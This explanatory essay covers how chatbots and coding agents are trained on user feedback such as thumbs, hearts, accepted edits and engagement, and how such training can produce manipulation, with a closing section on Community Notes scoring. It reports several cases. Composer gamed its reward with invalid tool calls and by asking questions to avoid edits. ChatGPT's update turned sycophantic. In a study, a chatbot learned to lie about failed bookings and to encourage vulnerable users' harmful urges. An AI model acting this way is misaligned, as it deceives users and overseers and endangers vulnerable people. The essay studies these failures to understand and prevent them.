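Meta asked annotators which answer was more engaging, so training on their choices still aims at engagement. Their choices were also noisy. In one experiment, reward models' predictions matched about 60% of choices made by a single annotator, and 71% to 73% of choices on which three annotators agreed.

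Some bad habits had sources other than the reward. Meta removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise an answer's score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the chatbot imitating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The company therefore began cleaning up the conversations it uses as training prompts, in addition to cleaning up the reward.

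### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The updated model agreed with users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest official account.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer training data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

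A signal can lose influence even if nobody changes it. Suppose the total reward is the main score plus a weight times the predicted approval from users, and the chatbot can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main score | Predicted approval | Total with weight 0.3 | Total with weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.24 |

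The main score favours the honest answer in both cases, but raising the weight from the lower value to the higher one moves the flattering answer ahead. Several changes that each favour agreement slightly can together reverse the ranking even if none does so alone, so testing them separately can miss the problem.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. It is unclear how much of the feedback signal was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, described thumbs ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models and attributed the problem to "too much" focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI could measure the new reward's effect by training the update with and without it and comparing the two versions. Neither post reports such a test, so the new reward's role is plausible but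 unmeasured.

### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. It also did well in a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people used the product. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so a good result in a test that also counted them was only weak evidence that the model had improved.

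Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

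A New York Times investigation later described the decision less favourably. The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports that one version of the update, called HH internally, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to improve engagement. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) reports that the investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

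In both accounts, staff had concerns, the tests were positive and OpenAI released the update. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was and why managers overruled it. The newspaper also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases are not evidence about this update in particular. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

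### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and stop a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let some users try certain updates early. These changes affect how the company checks a model, but experts told Fortune (2025) that eliminating sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

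OpenAI has said less about how it now uses ratings in training. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, but did not say what had changed or whether thumbs ratings still served as a reward. It also said that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

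In the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. If the Times is right that HH won on return visits, this measure would not have caught the April problem. People can come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it always agrees with them. Commercial pressure also continued. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and wanted to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

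Evidence about the result is anecdotal. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users complain that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but the writer's five tests suggest otherwise.

### Accepted code

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, and its signals come from programmers at work. One of its features, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, which she can accept with a single key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained it on these decisions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

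0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be a distraction.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. The model therefore seems to have improved mainly by making fewer unwanted suggestions.

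*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version through tests, including one based on its own engineers' work, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

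The speed helps because reinforcement learning works best on data from the model it is updating. Reactions to an older version show less about the current version's mistakes. Meta found the same in an A/B test, where training on prompts from the latest version's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 found these changes:

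| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post gives no margins of error or number of users, so it is hard to judge how certain these gains are. Faster answers alone may also have made people more satisfied. Chai found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, with no change in what the chatbot wrote. Like OpenAI, Cursor tested its model on user reactions similar to the ones it trains on.

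### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Training on real users led Composer to exploit the reward in two ways. First, it began making invalid tool calls, such as a garbled command to open a file, on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded any example that contained one. Suppose success scores 1 point, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. Trying has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call scores 0 because Cursor discards the example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

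The second problem was harder to spot because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a question instead. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, but it doesn't describe the new formula.

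Both problems came from an option with a reward of zero. Tab included the same option deliberately, because a tool that nobody has asked for help should often stay silent. But when a programmer has given an agent a job, that option lets the agent avoid the work. Meta's thumbs-up data had the opposite flaw, which was that it undervalued clarifying questions. A question's usefulness depends on whether the chatbot needed the answer, and neither reward measured that.

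### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real programmers notice when their work isn't getting done, so each attempt at reward hacking in effect alerts the developers to a flaw.

A programmer who asks for a working login page and gets a broken one will usually complain or delete the code, which gives some evidence that the code failed. Training on live use also avoids a weakness of simulations. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that models can sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and then behave differently than they do in production.

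But users' annoyance helps only if it lowers the reward or prompts someone to investigate. When Composer stopped making risky edits, the reward did not fall. Cursor caught the problem because someone was monitoring how often the agent edited code. The company's argument assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", but reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

Users exposed the flattery in ChatGPT's update within days of its release, but the earlier thumbs ratings and A/B test had been positive. Users had found single answers pleasant, and the pattern became obvious only over many conversations. A reward learned from real users' feedback can therefore be wrong even while some of the same users are complaining.

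Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for the next model used simulated coding tasks. While monitoring the training, the company noticed the agent writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or ignoring every tool except the terminal. It added rewards to discourage these habits without waiting for users to complain. Careful monitoring seems to have mattered as much as the source of the feedback.

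Cursor still relies heavily on synthetic tasks, and says it used 25 times as many for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. On a synthetic task, a test can check whether the program works. A user's reaction adds evidence about things tests often miss, such as whether the agent understood an unclear request.

Dissatisfied messages and edits kept both miss some failures. A security hole can stay in the code for months without a user complaining, and an agent that writes plausible but insecure code would score well on edits kept. Cursor typically gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, which is enough time for a user to notice that a button doesn't work, but not that the program loses data once a month.

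### How close each signal is to a finished task

Users give these signals at different stages of a task, which affects what they can know about the result.

| Signal | When the user gives it | How a poor answer can earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Another message (Chai, Meta's characters) | During the conversation | It provokes or confuses her |
| Heart (Meta AI) | Often at the end of a chat | It is warm and says goodbye |
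| Thumbs-up (ChatGPT) | After reading, often before acting on the answer | It agrees with her |
| Accepted suggestion (Cursor Tab) | Often before running the code | It looks right |
| Edit kept (Cursor Composer) | After she has had a chance to run the code | It has a fault nobody has found |

A feedback signal is generally more trustworthy if a bad result would make it negative. A programmer has a reason to delete broken code, for example, but a user may still enjoy reading bad advice. A companion app has no task to finish, and someone who enjoys a conversation with it may have got exactly what they wanted. Developers of these apps can collect later signals by asking users about a conversation the next day or tracking whether they return, but neither shows success as clearly as a program that runs.

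The published failures roughly fit this ordering. Cursor's two problems came from how it scored actions that produced no edit, so it could fix them by changing the scoring. Meta and OpenAI found that approval itself favours warmth and agreement, which is harder to correct because users really liked those answers. But these are only a few products, and each company chose what to publish. Coding also has other advantages, such as automatic tests. Of the four companies, only Chai directly compared different user signals on the same chatbot, and it measured success by conversation length and retention, not by whether people got what they needed.

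The same button can also mean different things within one product. A thumbs-up for a spreadsheet formula probably means that the formula worked, but one for advice to leave a job may mean only that the user had already decided to leave. Meta's gains in hearts were largest in relationship support and role-play, where there is least to check. A developer could give ratings more weight for requests with a checkable result than for personal advice, though this requires software that can distinguish the two.

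Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between instructions. They think feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help if users inspect the result. A programmer who comes back to thousands of changed lines may only check that the program starts, and an edit she kept without reading would still count as a success.

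## When a system learns to influence the people who rate it

A programmer who keeps code she hasn't read misleads the system by accident, but a system can also learn to cause misleading feedback. Whether a user clicks, returns or gives a thumbs-up depends partly on what the system has just shown or told her. A system that maximises positive feedback can therefore get more of it either by serving her better or by changing what she knows, feels or wants.

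If raters mistake confidence for accuracy, a chatbot can earn higher ratings by sounding certain, though better-trained raters would see through this. If raters can't see part of its work, it can hide a failure there, which they would catch if they could see everything. And if it deals with the same people for long enough, it may shift their preferences towards things that are easier to provide. Neither better training nor full visibility fixes this last problem, because people's ratings are then honest and well informed but apply a different standard.

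### What counts as manipulation

Most influence is harmless, as when a teacher changes what pupils believe or a good review changes what people want to watch. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions of manipulation in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they draw on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward during training. It has intent if its behaviour looks like part of a plan to reach some objective, whether or not the software has a mind. Its influence is covert to the degree that people don't know how it is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without it.

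Each idea is hard to apply. A system with an incentive to manipulate may never discover how, while an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring people to opt out of organ donation, rather than opt in, raises registrations by relying on inertia, which some would call manipulation for a good cause. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. To measure harm, a researcher has to choose a baseline, since people also change their minds without software. These difficulties matter to regulators too, because some laws ban manipulation. Carroll and Chan's team does not settle on a definition, but it expects much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, which developers can change.

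### Which preferences should count

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes that what people want stays the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the reward for an action is

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new symbol, θ, stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change θ as well as s, so she may value the same action differently before and after it. The mathematics does not determine which of these two values should count.

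In one of their examples, a recommender can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Suppose, with simpler numbers than theirs, that it plans two evenings for him. At first, Bob values an evening of news at 1 and an evening of conspiracy videos at −10. After one evening of the videos, he values them at 10 and the news at 0 from then on.

| Whose preferences count | News on both evenings | Conspiracy videos on both evenings |
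|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 1 + 1 = 2 | −10 − 10 = −20 |
| Bob's at the end | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Bob's on each evening | 1 + 1 = 2 | −10 + 10 = 0 |

The news is far better by Bob's initial preferences, but the videos are far better by his final ones, and he would sincerely say so if asked.

If each evening is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, the news still wins over two evenings. But if the recommender plans for a third, the news earns 3 and the videos earn −10 + 10 + 10 = 10. Converting Bob earns 11 points less than showing him the news on the first evening, but 9 more on every evening after that. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is permanent. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person, and it plans far enough ahead, it will always make the change,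 however much reward it loses at first. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks score outcomes in roughly this way, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Standard RLHF is closer to using final preferences, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. If the answer has persuaded them, their judgement reflects that influence.

Using only initial preferences would avoid rewarding Bob's conversion, but it causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn what he wants, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable.

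The numbers alone aren't enough to determine which preferences deserve priority. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who hates her first week of running and loves it from then on, yet many people would give priority to the runner's later preferences and to Bob's earlier ones. The two cases differ in how the preferences came about, which the reward function doesn't record. Carroll and Foote's team compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Each one either rewarded some influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing.

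### Incentives that training hides

A system can have an incentive to change people but never act on it, because its training doesn't show that doing so would improve its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this protection can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. For example, a news recommender that is scored on predicting clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If its developers train it on one click at a time, it can't learn that driving readers away improves its score.

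In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying in the next round, which made it easier to predict. With ordinary training, programs learned to guess zero. The researchers added an outer loop, which ran several copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often accepted a worse score in one round to make the next round easier, although the definition of success had not changed.

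On a simulated news site, adding the outer loop made readers' interests drift sooner, faster and further. The result shows that a change in training method can strengthen this effect, but not how much real readers would drift, because Krueger and colleagues built the site so that recommendations changed people's interests. Companies run a similar outer loop when they A/B test versions of a product for several weeks and keep the one that people use most. A model trained only to get the next click might still move towards influencing people, because these tests favour versions that do.

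### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a chatbot would discover such strategies by itself. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both groups, then collected new conversations with the updated version. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, suits the feedback that real products collect because it needs only separate good and bad examples, not two answers to the same question.

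The conversations covered four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
| Advice | The conversation after they had tried something risky and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users would try it |
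| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in almost all settings, but it gave some bad advice about risky actions. It picked up the harmful habits within a few rounds, and they became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed.

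Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, because the chatbot exploited flaws in how people give ratings. They think the older term "feedback tampering" fits deeper and more lasting changes to what people value. These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so they are better evidence of deception and flattery than of changed preferences.

### Finding the 2%

Most people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers added users who gave high ratings to sound advice. They also gave the chatbot notes on each user's background and character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while behaving properly with the vast majority.

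Some invented ratings show why such a small group is enough:

| Answer | Rating from a vulnerable user | Rating from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 5 | 8 |
| Encouragement | 9 | 2 |

If the chatbot gives everyone sound advice, its average rating is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94. If it encourages only the vulnerable users, the average is 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the change, but the chatbot's rating is four points higher in every conversation with a vulnerable user. If it couldn't distinguish the two groups, encouraging everyone would raise the average only if more than 60% of users were vulnerable. Personal information therefore makes the problem worse, though it also lets a chatbot give better help.

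The chatbot could target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In further tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the researchers made the colour each group liked the only difference in the notes, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red and spare those who liked blue. When both groups started with identical messages, the chatbot had to learn from their later replies and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

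The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and was often openly willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But developers who hope to catch manipulation by reading a model's reasoning could miss it, because much of that reasoning would sound caring.

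### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, which could have made a developer more confident in a chatbot that was hardly any safer.

They then had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove harmful conversations before each round. This worked better, though none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In therapy and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned bad habits from borderline conversations that got through. In booking, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The filtering model could see that the booking had failed, and its instructions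 gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. But the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips instead. This is harder for users to detect, because a traveller will eventually find out that she has no ticket but may never realise that the chatbot influenced her decision to stay at home.

Standard tests would probably not have caught the problem either. Training on exploitable feedback often had no effect on the chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity, and it had none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Such tests don't contain the personal details that trigger the harmful behaviour. A developer would have to examine conversations like the ones used in training, which outside testers usually can't do.

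### Would real users teach the same lesson?

The main weakness of these experiments is that no real people took part. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up were also artificial. The booking tool kept failing, and risky actions led to pleasant experiences. In most settings the simulated user was another copy of Llama, so the chatbot may partly have learned which responses Llama rates highly.

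Williams and colleagues reply that running the experiment on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, and that the 2% result makes realism less important because the simulation only has to be right about a small minority. This is a good answer to the complaint that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. But the argument also requires real vulnerable people to reveal themselves in conversation and reward harmful answers often enough for training to pick up the pattern. Real users rate very few answers, whereas the simulated users rated every one.

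The same team got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and with a simpler training method. They also cite a 2024 user study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led chatbots to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study had real participants, but it concerned whether answers were correct, not whether a chatbot would single out vulnerable people.

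Meta's training on hearts and OpenAI's flattering update to ChatGPT are closer to real-world tests, and neither company reported that its chatbot had targeted vulnerable users. Both companies also used other rewards, such as one for safety, which the simulations lacked. But average results would not reveal a problem confined to a few users. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's model for predicting hearts read up to ten turns of conversation before each answer, so it had some information about what each user was likely to reward.

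### How people respond

How much a chatbot gains from manipulation depends on how easily people are swayed and how well they rate it afterwards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both in a randomised trial with 233 people. Participants considered hypothetical decisions about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

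All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. One had instructions to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering participants towards a particular harmful option, with 100 points for that option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option: money | Switched to a harmful option: emotions | Found it helpful: money | Found it helpful: emotions |
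|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money (35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal), but the table's figures match the reported effect size. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal greatly increased harmful choices, and the list of tactics did not increase the number of people who switched.

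The helpfulness ratings matter more for anyone who trains on feedback. In the emotional scenarios, people found the assistant with only a hidden goal as helpful as the neutral one, so ratings would not have exposed it. Ratings were more informative in the financial scenarios, where 13% of people who used that assistant and 29% of those who used the one with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted. The trial shows that people are susceptible to an assistant instructed to manipulate them, but not that training on feedback would produce one. People might also be more careful with their own money.

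*Who's in Charge?*, from Anthropic and academic researchers, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude most often put beliefs at risk by flattering users and confirming what they already thought, and seldom by making something up.

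The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. Ratings were also above average when there was evidence that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. But they were well below average when there was evidence that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. Users seem to give lower ratings for a harm only when they have noticed it, and people usually don't notice that they have adopted a false belief.

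These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. People who come looking for agreement may just be easy to please. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they generated up to 32 answers and chose the one the model scored highest. This did little to change how often the chosen answers were disempowering. The reward model therefore didn't share the raw ratings' apparent bias towards such answers, but it didn't correct the problem either.

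Experiments on social media feeds have produced mixed results. The X experiment and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge both found that changing a feed can shift political attitudes, but the 2020 study that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed found no significant change in political polarisation. The X result came from switching an algorithm on and the 2020 result from switching one off, so both could be right if an algorithm's effects persist after it is removed. The theory predicts that an algorithm will change opinions because doing so increases engagement, but none of these experiments tested that.

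### Penalising changes in preference

One defence is to predict how a recommender will change people and penalise it for unwanted changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for engagement under users' current preferences, and for the value of the same items under both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed "naturally". They approximated natural development with a feed of random items.

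The table shows totals for simulated users:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards one narrow set of preferences and filled their feeds with things they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but engagement fell by 30%. The paper describes that drop as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The researchers also designed the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, and real preferences are more complicated.

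A random feed is an odd standard for what is natural, since nobody's tastes develop that way. The penalty also applies to good changes. Someone who discovers chess through a recommender and comes to love it has moved away from both her initial preferences and the ones she would have developed with a random feed.

### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for changing people, without trying to keep them as they are. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls part of a person's state "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it. Developers can then calculate the reward as if the system's actions had no effect on delicate parts, such as political beliefs. In Bob's case, the second evening of conspiracy videos would count as −10, as if the first had not changed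 him, so the system would gain nothing by converting him.

The system may still change Bob by accident, because its objective doesn't penalise this. The approach is safe only if accidental influence tends to be harmless. Developers also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate. A maths tutor or a therapy chatbot, for example, is meant to change what people think.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive by rotating several learners among separate groups of users, so that a learner that changed one group would not be there to benefit. This worked in their simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

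### Shorter horizons

A system that optimizes only for the next click can't learn a strategy that takes weeks to work. Shortening the horizon would protect Bob, because converting him increases the system's reward only from the third evening. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and Foote's team concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

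The chatbot in the simulated-thumbs experiments learned to lie in conversations of one or two turns, so short conversations do not guarantee safety. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns and found little additional harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer conversations to become more dangerous as training methods improve.

### Raters who know what happened next

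If people approve of an answer because they can't yet see its consequences, developers can ask them to rate it later or show them a prediction of those consequences first. *RLHS* (2025) tested the second approach by showing evaluators a simulation of what would follow from a chatbot's advice before they judged it. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, chatbots trained this way left users better off than chatbots trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. According to the paper, a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

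Asking people for feedback later works well when information was hidden from them at first. A traveller who learns at the airport that her booking never existed won't give the chatbot a thumbs-up. Later feedback helps much less when people's preferences have changed, because they judge by the preferences they ended up with. Bob, by then a committed conspiracy theorist, would approve of both evenings.

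Carroll and Foote's team proposes a stricter rule for such cases. A system may influence someone only if the person she is now, and every version of her the system could bring about, would prefer the result to having no system at all. A language tutor might pass, since a pupil is likely to welcome fluency both before and after she has it. Bob's recommender would not be allowed to act, because the two versions of him disagree about the videos. To apply the rule, developers would also have to know in advance what kinds of people their users could become.

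## Using feedback to govern platforms and models

Companies also use feedback for decisions outside training, such as whether to attach a correction to a post, what rules a chatbot should follow, and whether to release an update. Each decision depends on whose feedback counts. For instance, if a correction needed only a majority of raters, the political camp with more raters could choose which corrections everyone sees.

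### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter (now X) started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. To avoid majority rule, X displays a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method researchers call bridging-based ranking.

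Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula behind it. The three ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model predicts each one as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n seems after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. X infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings instead of asking about their politics, using the same matrix factorisation that Hu and colleagues used for television. A recommender uses the viewpoint term to predict what each person will like, whereas Community Notes ranks notes by i_n alone.

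Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and that μ and leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone. Two notes get these ratings:

| Note | Helpful, among the 80 | Helpful, among the 20 | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint f_n | Note's own term i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 100% | 10% | 82% | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| Bridging | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For the one-sided note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 1.0 for the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the smaller one, matching the ratings exactly. The note is popular largely because the larger camp agrees with it. X displays a note when i_n is at least 0.40, so it displays the less popular note but not this one.

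The real model also penalises large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on viewpoints. When either could explain a note's popularity, the model therefore favours the viewpoint. The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out the effect under X's current settings:

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r̄ is the average amount by which they exceed what the raters' leniency and viewpoints predict. The bridging note, with r̄ = 0.45, needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with r̄ = 0.6 needs only 18.

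Oddly, a favourable rating can remove a note. Suppose the bridging note has exactly 72 ratings, and a lenient rater, for whom the model predicted 0.8, rates it helpful. Her rating exceeds the prediction by only 0.2, which lowers the average enough to reduce i_n to 0.398.

Some ratings don't count. In the original version, X dropped raters whose early ratings matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time, and authors whose notes did badly. These filters removed about half of all raters. They kept out careless and malicious people, but also anyone who often disagreed with the consensus for good reasons.

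### Are the notes accurate?

Twitter chose the bridging algorithm partly based on a survey in December 2021. People who saw notes selected by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes selected by a large majority of raters were 22% less likely to agree. In a second survey with new notes, the reduction for the bridging algorithm fell to 26%. Some of that drop may be regressional Goodhart, since Twitter had picked the best of several algorithms, but the second survey also included notes that scored too low for public display. In A/B tests on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

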